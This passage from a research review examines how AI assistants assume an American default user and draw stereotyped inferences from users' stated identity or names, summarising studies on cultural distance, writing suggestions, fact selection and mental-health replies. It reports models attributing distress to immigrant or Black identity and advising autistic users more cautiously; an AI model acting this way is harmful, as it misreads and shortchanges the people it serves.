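| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 18.9 | 44.8 | 67.6 | 57.7 | 86.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 21.0 | 47.7 | 51.6 | 64.1 | 56.5 | 79.2 |

GPT-4o made the interviewer an outsider in only 6.5% of the American scripts, compared with more than 60% for Russia, the United Arab Emirates, Cuba and Papua New Guinea. All five models wrote the fewest outsider scripts for the United States and the most for Papua New Guinea. "Inclusion" and "individualism" were among the words most typical of the American scripts, while "lantern" and "piety" were typical of the Chinese ones and "tribes" and "ceremonial" of those set in Papua New Guinea.

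The judge's decisions are reasonably consistent with people's, but the question is hard. Two people labelled 100 of GPT-4o's scripts, and their agreement was 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement among the two people and the judge was 0.53. This may be a slight overestimate, because Wan and colleagues tried seven judges and kept the one that agreed best with the people. Errors of this size make individual percentages uncertain but are unlikely to explain the gap between 6.5% and 72.5%.

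The prompts may explain some of it. They were all in English, and one template describes the writer as a news correspondent. An English-speaking correspondent in Cuba could reasonably be a foreigner. But the same template produced a local reporter in the United States, so the models still seem to have assumed that an English-speaking journalist was American. The ten countries include no other rich English-speaking country, such as Britain or Australia, so the test can't show whether this default is specifically American or more broadly Western.

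Wan and colleagues then looked for a remedy. They first tested whether the models knew too little about the other countries by giving GPT-4o relevant documents from Wikipedia or Reddit while it wrote. This did not help. Next they tried instructions about fairness, such as telling the model to avoid stereotypes and ask open questions. They also had a model criticise and revise its own script, and in another version split the work between a critic and a reviser. A final version repeated the criticism and revision up to three times. They tested these remedies on 500 of the prompts.

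On average, self-revision reduced the gap between the United States and the other nine countries by 61%, and the separate critic and reviser reduced it by 63%. The repeated version, with results reported only for GPT-4o, reduced it by 78%.

The improvement is smaller than these numbers suggest. With GPT-4o, the repeated version raised the share of outsider scripts from 0% to 80% for the United States, and from an average of 61% to 93% for the other countries. In all five models, every remedy made outsider scripts more common for the United States and, on average, for the other countries. This was partly intentional, since the repeated version treated an insider's perspective as a fault to correct, and Wan and colleagues regard a consistent stance towards all cultures as fair. But the revised scripts mainly make American readers feel less at home, and would hardly make Zambian readers feel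 more so.

### Values surveys and naming the country

Some older research compares models' opinions with those of people in national surveys. The best-known example is *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023), whose later versions added models released up to May 2024. The researchers told five GPT models to answer as an average human being and asked each of them ten survey questions on matters such as trust, the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable. They then compared the answers with surveys from 107 countries and territories.

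They turned each set of answers into a point on a map. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and environmental protection. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values. The cultural distance between a model and a country is the straight line between their points:

*d = √[(x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²]*

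All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

Tao and colleagues then tried cultural prompting, telling the model that it was an average person born and living in a particular country. GPT-4o's average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its distance from Jordan fell to 0.36. But for 19–29% of countries, depending on the model, naming the country left the distance unchanged or increased it. GPT-4o's distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, from Switzerland from 0.45 to 2.48, and from Taiwan from 2.40 to 3.94.

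Those models are now old, but later tests have found the same general result. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Michalak and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on five open models and found them clustered in a similar part of the map. Naming the country reduced the average distance for all five. Wording optimised by a program reduced it further for four of them, though some countries remained badly matched. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) used different cultural measures and found that naming the country improved the match for seven of eight models but worsened it for Llama 3.1. Averaged across models, naming the country also worsened the match for Iran and France.

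The models' exact positions on these maps deserve less trust. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), Nguyen and Ahmad tested 12 models and could place ten, all on the self-expression side. But a friendly or combative tone in the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units, which is about GPT-4o's average distance from a country in the earlier study. For 42% of model-question combinations, answers varied more with wording and repeated sampling than they did between models. This is a serious problem for ranking models by culture, but less of one for the finding that they lean the same way.

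In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro how acceptable people would find 150 everyday situations, such as reading a newspaper or flirting in various places. They compared the estimates with ratings from more than 25,000 people, mostly students, in 90 societies. Even when the prompt named the society, the models' estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real ratings did. Prompts in the local language helped only modestly.

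When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. But when the answers were compared with how people had actually rated the situations, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th closest of the 90 societies. The default user in this study is thus the models' estimate of an American, which real Americans may not recognise either.

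### What changes when a user names their country

In most of these tests, the model had to imitate someone from a country or estimate what people there think. An ordinary user is more likely to say "I'm from Jordan" and expect a suitable answer. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared these situations in four models, using 101 survey questions and a distance scale from 0 to 1. Stating the user's country changed GPT-5.4's answers by 0.166 on average, but brought them only 0.007 closer to that country's survey results. Asking it to predict how someone from the country would answer brought them 0.073 closer. Prediction also worked best for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about equally well in each situation.

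The small improvement suggests that users can't count on an assistant to apply the information it has about their country just because they mention it. The result isn't a failure in itself, since a model shouldn't necessarily change its stated opinions to match a user's nationality. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) reports a similar problem with applying context that models infer from hints.

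Asking a model to speak as a local also has drawbacks. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, collected 600 questions about problems with friends, family, partners and colleagues. They compared English answers written "as a native speaker" of another language with answers that the same models wrote in that language and then translated. The native-speaker versions had warmer wording but less concrete advice and less attention to the feelings of the people involved. No speakers of these languages judged which version was better, so the study shows only that the two methods are not interchangeable.

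Knowing someone's country also reveals little about how people within it differ. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) compared ten models with survey respondents in ten countries. On religion and corruption, the models usually matched the most common views in a country but agreed with each other more than its people did. Mentioning Jordan in a question can therefore lead a model to assume a typical Jordanian user instead of an American one, and that typical Jordanian may be just as unlike the person asking.

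### Can an assistant avoid having a default?

Some defaults are unavoidable, because a recipe has to name ingredients and a date has to follow some country's rules. People leave out what seems obvious when they talk to each other, and an adviser who asked about every detail would be exhausting. For questions in English, assuming the user is American may also be right more often than assuming any other nationality.

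These points are true, but they don't justify hiding the default. An assistant can make an assumption and still let the user see or correct it. It can state the assumption, ask the user, or give examples from several settings. Wang and Suresh recommend versions of all three for questions about public rules and services. They discuss the drawbacks but did not measure them, and they call for studies with users.

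Stating the assumption is the easiest remedy. Adding "In the United States" to "the tax year ends on 31 December" tells a reader in India that the date may not apply. But that reader still has to send another message, which an American reader doesn't. The assistant also has to identify its assumptions. That is fairly easy with tax, but a week's meal plan relies on dozens of assumptions about kitchens, shops and prices, and listing them all would make the advice hard to find.

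Asking "Which country do you pay tax in?" avoids the wrong answer altogether, but everyone has to reply, including the people for whom the guess would have been right. Let *p* be the share of users for whom the guess is right, *c* the cost to a user of answering the question, and *h* the average harm from a wrong guess. Asking is better overall when

*c < (1 − p) × h*

If the AI's guess is right for 70% of users, asking is worthwhile when a wrong guess does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as the inconvenience of a question. Guessing the wrong unit for a blood sugar reading of 25 easily does that much harm, but choosing wrongly between oatmeal and roti probably doesn't. This comparison ignores who is harmed. If the AI guesses without asking, all the harm falls on the other 30%, whereas a question is a smaller inconvenience shared by everyone.

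Clarifying questions have other drawbacks. Wang and Suresh warn that frequent questions may be hardest on newcomers who don't know the official terms. Some people would rather not say where they live or come from, and their reply may lead the assistant to make further assumptions about them, as a name can. The assistant also has to use the reply correctly. When Mor-Lan and colleagues named the place in their factual questions, the more accurate models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes were American answers.

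If an answer gives examples from several settings, nobody has to send the extra message. This works well for food, where "oatmeal, roti or rice porridge" is barely longer than "oatmeal". It works less well for rules, because a list of tax dates soon becomes long and someone has to decide which countries to include. The models tested by Mor-Lan and colleagues tended to add the United States, giving a correct local answer and an unnecessary American one in 17.5% of replies on average. For example, a reply in Korean to a question about the user's international phone code listed Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan. A reader in Honduras may still not find their own country in such a list.

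The best choice depends on the consequences of a wrong guess. If one could cause serious harm, the assistant should ask about the user's circumstances before giving advice that depends on them. When a fact varies by country, the assistant can usually say which country it means and offer to check another. For everyday examples such as meals, two or three varied suggestions will often be enough, provided they don't always come from the same countries.

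## How much help a correct answer gives

People can often repair an answer that was meant for someone else, so a mismatch doesn't make it useless. Its usefulness *U* to a reader *r* is the benefit *B* of having the answer minus the adaptation work *W* it requires:

*U(r) = B(r) − W(r)*

Suppose two shop owners, one in Ohio and one in Kisumu in western Kenya, ask an AI assistant to draft a reminder to a customer whose payment is a month late. They receive the same polite and accurate letter, which would have taken either of them 30 minutes to write. The Ohio owner adds a name and an amount in 3 minutes. The Kisumu owner needs 18 minutes to replace the instructions for posting a cheque with a mobile-money number and to rewrite an opening that would sound cold to a longtime customer. The letter saves the first owner 27 minutes and the second 12.

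An answer that needs more adapting can still help more. If the Kisumu owner finds formal English difficult and would have needed an hour to write the letter, the AI's letter saves 42 minutes, which is more than it saves in Ohio. The Kisumu owner could also send the letter unchanged, which takes no work, but the customer may be offended and not know how to pay, so the letter brings less benefit. Researchers have to measure both parts of the formula to find out who gains more.

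### The work of making an answer fit

Some early evidence on this kind of effort comes from voice assistants. In *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) asked 30 African Americans to keep a two-week diary of their experiences with voice technology. Twenty-eight said they had changed the way they spoke in order to be understood. The researchers had chosen people who already believed their speech caused errors, so the share among all Black users is probably lower.

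Liang and Wassink surveyed 215 speakers of under-served dialects in four parts of the United States for *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026). When a voice system failed, 83% repeated themselves and about half stopped using it. One participant from the Gulf Coast said, "I put on my white voice when I use it." In *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), Black users of writing tools described similar effort, such as going back to restore words the software had not accepted. People in these studies were mostly working around the technology's errors, so the findings offer little evidence about the work that a correct answer requires.

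For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues interviewed 27 people at 21 small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria in 2023. The interviewees said that producing a draft was rarely the hard part. They rewrote text that made them sound like a robot, added local details to their prompts, replaced foreign sources with local ones and tried other tools. Some gave up on a feature. Workers elsewhere also check facts and edit drafts to sound like themselves, so only part of this effort comes from a poor local fit, and the interviews can't show how large that part is.

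Counting edits also wouldn't show how much an answer helped. In *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025), a German writer corrected a level of formality that was wrong for the event, and a Swahili writer replaced a phrase that made no sense in context. Each changed only a few words but considered the correction important.

*Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Among the 385 whose complaints fitted the study's categories, 52% reported a problem with language, culture or tone, and 34% reported wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources. People with complaints about reliability were more likely to check answers elsewhere than those without them (91.5% against 80.8%). Complaints about language and culture made no significant difference to checking (86.0% against 82.7%), which makes sense, because confirming a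 fact with a web search doesn't fix the tone of a letter. The survey counted complaints but didn't measure how much time users spent dealing with them, and it had no comparison group in another country, such as the United States.

Developers can also decide whether they or their users do the work of dealing with dialect words. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (2025) describes a veterinary chatbot in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that didn't recognise some local words, including words for "fever". The developers began adding dialect words to its instructions, but the list kept growing. Eventually the farmers had to use "standard Tamil", which shifted the work from a few developers to every farmer who spoke a dialect.

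### A timed experiment in India and the United States

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) measured time directly. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and kept only people who had lived in one country all their lives. Each participant wrote four texts in English of at least 50 words each. Three were about their favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave.

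The researchers randomly assigned 36 Indians and 29 Americans to write with AI help. As these participants typed, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time in grey, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. The suggestions had a clear Western slant. For Indian participants, the first food suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. The first celebrity suggested was never the one the participant wrote about.

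The study measured reliance as the share of characters in the finished text that came from suggestions, excluding any that the writer had deleted.

| Average per text | Indian participants | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Time with AI | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Reduction in time | 35% | 30% |
| Suggestions accepted | 25% | 19% |
| Reliance on AI | 53% | 42% |

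In the study, AI saved Indians about 99 seconds per text and Americans about 71. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.34), and the experiment was too small to establish which group saved more time. The 95% confidence interval runs from Indians saving 85 seconds more than Americans to saving 30 seconds less. These times don't show the "greater efficiency gains" for Americans that the study's abstract reports.

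The claim in the abstract depends on another measure, productivity per suggestion, which is words written per second divided by the number of suggestions accepted. It was significantly lower for Indians. However, this ratio tends to fall as people accept more suggestions, because the speed includes words they typed themselves. Suppose two people write 0.30 words per second unaided and every accepted suggestion adds 0.02. The one who accepts two suggestions reaches 0.34 words per second, or 0.17 per suggestion, while the one who accepts four reaches 0.38, or 0.095 per suggestion, although every suggestion helped equally. Agarwal and colleagues limited the comparison to texts with at most seven accepted suggestions, which doesn't remove the problem.

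They also report that Indians had to edit suggestions more often, changing at least one suggestion in 63.5% of texts, compared with 59.4% for Americans. To test this gap, they resampled the data 100 times and treated the results as independent observations, which can make almost any difference look significant. Each group's percentage had a standard deviation of more than four points across the resamples, so a four-point gap could easily be chance. Indians also accepted more suggestions, so they had more chances to edit one. The experiment doesn't show that the suggestions were less useful to Indians, at least in the time they saved.

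### When writing becomes more American

The evidence that AI changed how Indians wrote is stronger. The researchers used a program to turn each text into a list of numbers representing its content and style, then compared the lists using cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1. The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it.

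They also trained a program to guess the author's country. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% for texts written without AI to 83.5% for texts written with it. For the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, little better than the 55% it could have got by always guessing "Indian". An email requesting leave rarely mentions food or festivals, so AI probably changed the phrasing as well as the subject matter. Better grammar probably doesn't explain the drop, since AI did not significantly reduce grammatical errors in the Indian texts.

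AI made Americans write more like each other too, but it moved Indian writing toward unaided American writing (*d* = 0.22) more than it moved American writing toward unaided Indian writing (*d* = 0.12). Both effects are small, and they may differ partly because Indians used the suggestions more.

Without AI, one participant described celebrating Diwali by worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, writing with AI, mentioned lamps and fireworks but ended with gifts and a time "filled with happiness and warmth". One participant writing about biryani without AI specified the Malabar style, nutmeg and date chutney, while one writing with AI praised "rich flavors and spices". Sushi was a favourite food in three of the Indian texts written with AI and in none written without it. Different people wrote the texts being compared, so nobody knows what those who used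 AI would have written without it.

Whether such changes are harmful depends partly on what the text is for. The email is meant to get two weeks off, and a conventional request may work well. A dyslexic sales lead interviewed by Abdulhamid and colleagues valued ChatGPT's professional English, but still edited it to "sound like me". By contrast, someone asked to describe a favourite festival presumably wants to convey what makes it special, and generic phrases do that badly. Suggestions that save a writer a minute and a half can still do harm by leaving out the goddess.

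Agarwal and colleagues call their results evidence of "AI colonialism". One objection is that participants were free to ignore the suggestions and usually did. Many Indians also write international English by choice, and it would be patronising to treat every American-sounding sentence as a loss. But accepting a suggestion is weak evidence of approval, because pressing a key is easier than finding other words. It would be a better test to show writers both versions and ask which they would keep, but the experiment didn't do this.

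### Which true facts an answer includes

Readers can fix a mismatch only if they notice it. Someone who eats roti can see that a meal plan recommends toast, but someone who receives five true facts can't see the ones the assistant left out. A poor selection may therefore make an answer less useful even when the reader does nothing to adapt it.

Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested in *ConsistencyAI* whether models select different facts for different people. In November 2025 they asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, such as vaccine safety, housing costs and abortion access. They repeated each request for 100 invented users whose age, sex, education, occupation and other details reflected the American population. They measured the cosine similarity between the answers but did not check whether the facts were true.

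Average similarity was 0.86 across all models, ranging from 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Grok 4. Answers about the trade deficit, which has standard official statistics, were the most consistent (0.92), and those about housing costs were the least consistent (0.82). The score also depends on wording, so 0.86 doesn't mean that 86% of the facts were the same.

To allow for random variation between answers, the researchers sent one question about genetically modified food 100 times with the same invented user. For 20 of the 25 models, these answers were more alike than those for different users, so the description of the user probably had some effect. When the researchers compared only the organisations and other names mentioned, 14 models showed this pattern, about as many as would be expected by chance. The researchers ran this check on only one topic and one user, so they can't tell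 how much of the variation on other topics was random.

The clearest example of selection came from Qwen3-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When asked whether the US-Mexico border was secure, it began some answers with facts about enforcement, such as the work of the border agency, and others with geography, such as the border's length of 1,954 miles. The users who received enforcement facts first had an average age of 39 and were 51% female, while those who received geography first had an average age of 21 and were 64% female.

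The evidence is too weak to support the conclusion by Banyas and colleagues that the model links age and sex to political views on border control. An average age of 21 suggests that the geography group included many children and teenagers, and the model may have used geography as an easier introduction. Among 100 users, a 13-point difference in the share of women could also be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did simplify its answers to the same question for a small group of users, all under 21, and in one case compared border documents to a library card.

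Some selection of information is clearly helpful. A renter and a homeowner who ask how housing costs are changing need different figures, and a child may need a simpler explanation than an adult. These differences affect what each person can use. Selection is much harder to defend when the assistant guesses from someone's sex which side of a political issue they want to hear about, or leaves out a fact that could change their decision. For example, knowing the length of the border doesn't help someone judge whether it is secure.

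Banyas and colleagues suggest instructing models to present facts objectively, whoever is asking. If applied strictly, this instruction could also stop the renter from getting figures on rent. Models might do better to give everyone the same central facts and then add the ones that matter to each user.

### What different groups get done

The most direct way to measure usefulness is to give people a task and compare how well they do with and without an assistant. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues did this with 1,174 adults in Argentina in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026). Participants read an email from an imaginary boss and a short report with a chart and a table, then wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. Some participants, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

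Without AI, participants with more education scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than those with less. With AI, the gap was 0.14, about three-quarters smaller, because the less educated group improved by 1.24 standard deviations and the more educated group by 0.83. When everyone then answered follow-up questions without the assistant, less educated participants who had used AI did slightly better than those who had not, so they had learned something rather than just copying its answers.

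This is good evidence that people with less education can gain more from the same assistant. But the task required little adaptation work, because all the participants were in Argentina, the report contained the necessary information, and the assistant already had a copy. The result therefore mainly reflects the large benefit to people who would have struggled alone, and may not apply when advice has to fit a reader's own circumstances.

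Cruces and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI advice had no significant average effect on the revenues and profits of Kenyan entrepreneurs. The advice helped those who had been doing well and hurt those who had been doing badly. One possible explanation is that the stronger entrepreneurs were better at recognising which advice suited their business.

In education, accurate answers can also help some students more than others. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), Yi, Xie and colleagues randomly gave some of 318 university students access to GPT while they studied game theory or Python programming. All the students then took an exam without GPT. Those from higher-ranked universities and those with more prior knowledge tended to benefit more from access, even though almost all of GPT's answers to the Python exercises were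 correct.

These students were also more likely to attempt a problem before asking for help, or to check the model's answer. These habits accounted for about 30% of the link between background and exam score in Python, and 14–19% in game theory. The researchers didn't assign the habits at random, so stronger students may have had both better habits and better scores. Only 54 students used AI in the Python course, which makes the Python estimate particularly uncertain.

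There is less evidence on health, where people who can't easily see a doctor could benefit most. *Prioritizing Equity in Design and Implementation of Consumer-Facing Digital Resources* notes that people who face barriers to care are especially likely to use generative AI for health information. It also finds little evidence on how to design AI decision aids that serve people equitably.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a study in which 1,298 people in Britain read medical scenarios and chose between options ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had help from a chatbot, and the researchers scored each person's decision, whatever the chatbot had said. With enough participants from each group, the same method could show whether people with less schooling or a different first language make equally good decisions after receiving equally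 accurate advice.

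## Assumptions drawn from a user's identity

An assistant can overlook important differences by treating everyone as the default user, but it can also assume too much from the little it knows about someone. Suppose a woman writes that she is an immigrant and has slept badly since her employer cut her hours. The assistant replies that uncertainty about her immigration status must be exhausting, although she may have been a citizen for twenty years. The reply is kind, and its advice about sleep may be correct, but it contains an identity-based assumption, which is a claim about a user inferred only from the user's group membership.

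### From a group to one person

The reasoning behind the reply has three steps:

1. Immigrants often face stress over their legal status.
2. This woman is an immigrant.
3. Stress over her legal status is therefore keeping her awake.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even though both premises are true. Many immigrants don't worry about their status, and those who do can still lose sleep over something else.

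Strong evidence about the group doesn't fix the problem. Suppose 15% of people in a group are depressed, compared with 10% of everyone else, and discrimination explains the whole difference. Of every 15 depressed people in the group, about ten would have been depressed anyway. An assistant that blames discrimination every time is right about five of them and wrong about ten. If depression is *r* times as common in the group as elsewhere, the share of cases due to discrimination is

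*(r − 1) / r*

which is one third when *r* is 1.5. Depression would have to be more than twice as common in the group before the assumption was right more often than wrong. (This is a simplification, since discrimination can also worsen a depression that someone would have had anyway.)

What the user says is usually better evidence. The woman has already given a likely cause, her reduced hours, which makes the other possibilities less likely.

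### The same posts with one added sentence

In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how often models make this kind of assumption. They collected 654 posts expressing suicidal thoughts and 153 about loneliness from a Reddit support community, and 500 posts from another collection. They excluded posts that already mentioned the writer's identity. Then they added a sentence such as "I'm an immigrant" to the start of each post and changed nothing else.

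Nine of the 16 conditions gave the writer a marginalised identity (gay, lesbian, bisexual, trans, Black, Latino, Muslim, disabled or immigrant), and four gave a majority identity (straight, cisgender, White or Christian). Two described the writer as a student or a teacher, to test whether any personal detail would have the same effect, and one added no personal detail.

Gemini-3.8-Flash, GPT-4o-mini and four small open models answered every version twice, once with a simple instruction to be helpful and empathetic and once with detailed instructions drawn up with a clinician. This produced about 250,000 answers, which GPT-5-nano then labelled.

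With the simple instruction, the added sentence barely affected the usual measures of safety. Refusal rates for marginalised and majority identities differed by at most two percentage points in all but one comparison. The models recognised a risk of suicide at widely different rates, from 50% for Phi-4-mini to at least 96% for Gemini, but each model's rates for the two kinds of identity were less than two points apart. The same was true of how often the models gave a crisis line or similar resource.

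The explanations for the writer's distress changed more. On the Reddit posts about suicidal thoughts, Gemini attributed the distress to the writer's identity in 4.6% of answers to marginalised users and 0.5% of answers to majority users. On the other collection, the figures were 8.7% and 0.3%. Qwen3.5-9B had almost the same rates as Gemini. The gaps were between 0.3 and 1.5 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and MedGemma, and Phi-4-mini almost never did this.

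In one post, which the researchers paraphrase, someone who had always supported their friends felt alone after their only close friend died. When nothing was added to the post, the model called this "a common tragedy in one-sided friendships". When the post began with "I'm Black", the model called it "a very common experience, especially for Black people" and said that others often expect them to be "strong" or "happy". Both replies are warm, but the second generalises about race instead of discussing the friendships the writer described.

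The models made this kind of attribution most often for immigrants. Gemini did so in 14% of its answers to immigrants on the Reddit posts about suicidal thoughts and in 34% on the other collection. Qwen's rates were 11% and 20%. Immigrants were one of nine marginalised groups but accounted for more than a third of Gemini's attributions.

The table shows the percentage of answers to the Reddit posts, across all six models, that attributed distress to the stated identity or offered a resource specific to it, such as Trans Lifeline.

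| Added identity | Suicidal thoughts: attributed | Suicidal thoughts: resource | Loneliness: attributed | Loneliness: resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrant | 5.1 | 0.8 | 14.3 | 4.0 |
| Trans | 3.5 | 19.0 | 8.6 | 13.5 |
| Black | 2.1 | 8.3 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Disabled | 1.4 | 0.7 | 7.0 | 2.3 |
| Muslim | 0.3 | 8.7 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| White | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Teacher | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

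The models were most likely to attribute a user's distress to their identity when the user was an immigrant, but they rarely gave immigrants a resource related to that identity. They made such attributions about three times as often on posts about loneliness as on posts that mentioned suicide, where their responses may have focused on safety. The loneliness posts are probably closer to what people usually tell a chatbot.

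The smaller differences may not be real. On the Reddit posts about suicidal thoughts, the judge flagged 1.7% of Gemini's answers even when the post had no added sentence stating the writer's identity. Gemini's rates for lesbian, bisexual and Muslim writers were similar, between 1.1% and 2.0%. Llama's average for marginalised writers was 0.4%, slightly below its rate for posts with no added sentence.

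People usually mention things for a reason, so an assistant may treat it as relevant when a message opens with "I'm an immigrant". Opening with "I'm a teacher" should then have the same effect, but Gemini attributed distress to teaching in only 0.5% of answers, even though teaching can also be stressful.

### The clinician's instructions and the judge

With the clinician's instructions, attributions fell to 0.3% of answers on the Reddit posts about suicidal thoughts and 0.8% on the other collection. Gemini's rate for immigrants on those Reddit posts fell from 14.4% to 0.3%. Crisis resources appeared in 93–100% of answers.

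The instructions don't mention identity. They tell the model to assess the risk first. If the writer seems to be in crisis, the model should reply in under about 150 words, acknowledge the distress, give emergency contacts and ask whether the writer is safe, without general advice. A reply that short leaves little room for speculation about causes. The models also referred to identity less often in general, so the result doesn't show that they could discuss it when it was relevant and leave it out when it wasn't.

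To check the judge, one of the researchers read 50 answers. They agreed with 24 of the 25 attributions it had flagged and found none in 25 answers it had not flagged. Most flagged attributions are therefore probably genuine, but 25 unflagged answers are too few to show how many the judge missed. Finding none is compatible with attributions in up to about 11% of unflagged answers, a higher rate than most in the study. The sample was also too small to show whether the judge flagged answers to immigrants more readily than answers to White writers.

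The study also cannot show whether any explanation was wrong. The researchers invented the identities, so they had no real immigrant to ask whether immigration was the problem.

### Speaking for someone else

Goel and colleagues call this pattern compassionate othering, which means treating people with sympathy but as different from a supposed norm because of their group. They took the term from *Compassionate Othering* (Bauer, Wienke and Führer, 2024), a study of 124 medical students in Germany. Each student completed a story about a 22-year-old with abdominal pain, and in one version the patient had fled to Germany a year earlier.

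When the students made the pain psychosomatic, they blamed the other patient's pain on work or study, but always blamed the refugee's on his flight and his life as a refugee. The students in the stories were twice as likely to be warm and friendly towards the refugee, but only about half of the refugees received a diagnosis, compared with more than 80% of the other patients. The story mentioned the refugee's flight and almost nothing else about him, which encouraged the students to use it. Bauer and colleagues suggest that giving the other patient a detail such as a hobby might have produced more varied stories. Still, the students made the same assumption as the models, so training text written by people may well contain many examples of it.

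Goel and colleagues draw on the philosopher Linda Alcoff's 1991 essay on the problem of speaking for others to explain why a sympathetic assumption can still do harm. This line of work concerns who has the authority to describe another person's experience, and whose account other people accept. The bereaved writer had explained why they felt alone. An AI that offers a different explanation competes with theirs and speaks for a group whose members may disagree about it.

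The writer can correct the assistant, but that is tiring for someone in distress. They may also accept the explanation because it sounds knowledgeable, or stop talking because they feel misunderstood. Goel and colleagues cite research in which breakdowns of trust between therapists and patients affected whether treatment worked. Nobody has measured how often answers like these cause such a breakdown.

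All empathy involves some interpretation, and an assistant that only repeated people's words would be little comfort. But it can base its interpretation on what the writer said. "It sounds as though you gave your friends more than they gave you" goes beyond the writer's words and still comes from their account. The writer can also easily reject it, because it is phrased as an impression, not as knowledge of how Black people feel.

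### When the assumption changes the advice

ChatGPT makes similar assumptions. In *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*, Callihoo, Singh and colleagues (2026) put 50 questions from a counselling website to ChatGPT 5.3. They asked each question in three versions, first unchanged, then as a straight user and as an LGBTQIA+ user. ChatGPT mentioned the user's identity in reply to 39 of the LGBTQIA+ versions and two of the straight ones. The researchers judged the focus on identity unnecessary for nine of the LGBTQIA+ versions, one of the unchanged questions and none of the straight versions. For example, ChatGPT told a gay man who asked why he no longer laughed that being gay "can add an extra layer, even if things seem fine".

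These counts overstate how often a single answer would show a given behaviour, because the researchers ran each question three times and counted a behaviour if it appeared even once. In the unchanged question, a woman asked about hearing voices, and ChatGPT replied about bisexuality, which she hadn't mentioned. The app can remember details from earlier chats, and the researchers used its default settings, so an earlier test may have influenced the answer.

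Practical advice mostly stayed the same in that study. It changed much more in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models on everyday decisions, with and without a statement that the user was autistic. Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining social invitations in 74.4% of answers with the statement and 15.5% without it. All six models recommended declining invitations more often when told the user was autistic, and most also advised more often against dates, confrontations and unfamiliar choices.

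Stereotypes explain only part of this. The researchers also had users state a stereotypical trait directly, such as being introverted, and compared the effect with that of saying they were autistic. The two effects were only weakly related in most models. A general tendency to give autistic people cautious advice may explain some of the rest. The models had to choose one of two options, so they could not suggest a compromise such as going for one drink and leaving early.

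Wohn and colleagues interviewed 11 autistic adults, who disagreed about the advice. One "really appreciated" the caution because it might prevent burnout. Another was furious at a reply that discouraged an autistic user from asking someone out, and said the AI "takes a statistic and smears it across everybody".

Most of them would still tell an assistant they were autistic when asking for this kind of advice. Several suggested also describing the relevant traits or needs. A user who writes "Loud bars exhaust me" gives an assistant a good reason to suggest a quieter evening, whether or not the user is autistic.

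### What models infer from names

People rarely state their ethnicity when they ask for dinner ideas, but a chatbot may know their name. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) cite OpenAI's finding that a user's name is the most common single item in ChatGPT's memory. They tested how names affect answers, using 30 popular first names from each of 30 countries. They gave four open models a name along with questions about food, clothing and traditions, and counted an answer as culturally biased if it mentioned a presumed background or drew too heavily on one culture.

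Models favour some cultures even without a name, so the researchers subtracted that tendency:

*effect of the name = share of biased answers with the name − share without it*

Japanese, Korean and Indian names had some of the largest effects, roughly 20 to 35 percentage points. Most names had little effect. Some models gave fewer Swedish suggestions to users with Swedish names than to users with no name. GPT-4o-mini showed a broadly similar pattern in a smaller test.

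Many names belong to several cultures. For users called Jun, the share of biased answers was 19.5% for Japan, 10.1% for China and 2.8% for the Philippines, although the name is popular in all three. In another test, the models listed the countries a name might come from and then chose one. For 92.5% of the Canadian names, they listed Canada but chose another country. The United States may well be the most likely country for a name such as Mark, but the user should be able to see that the model has assumed it, as with any default.

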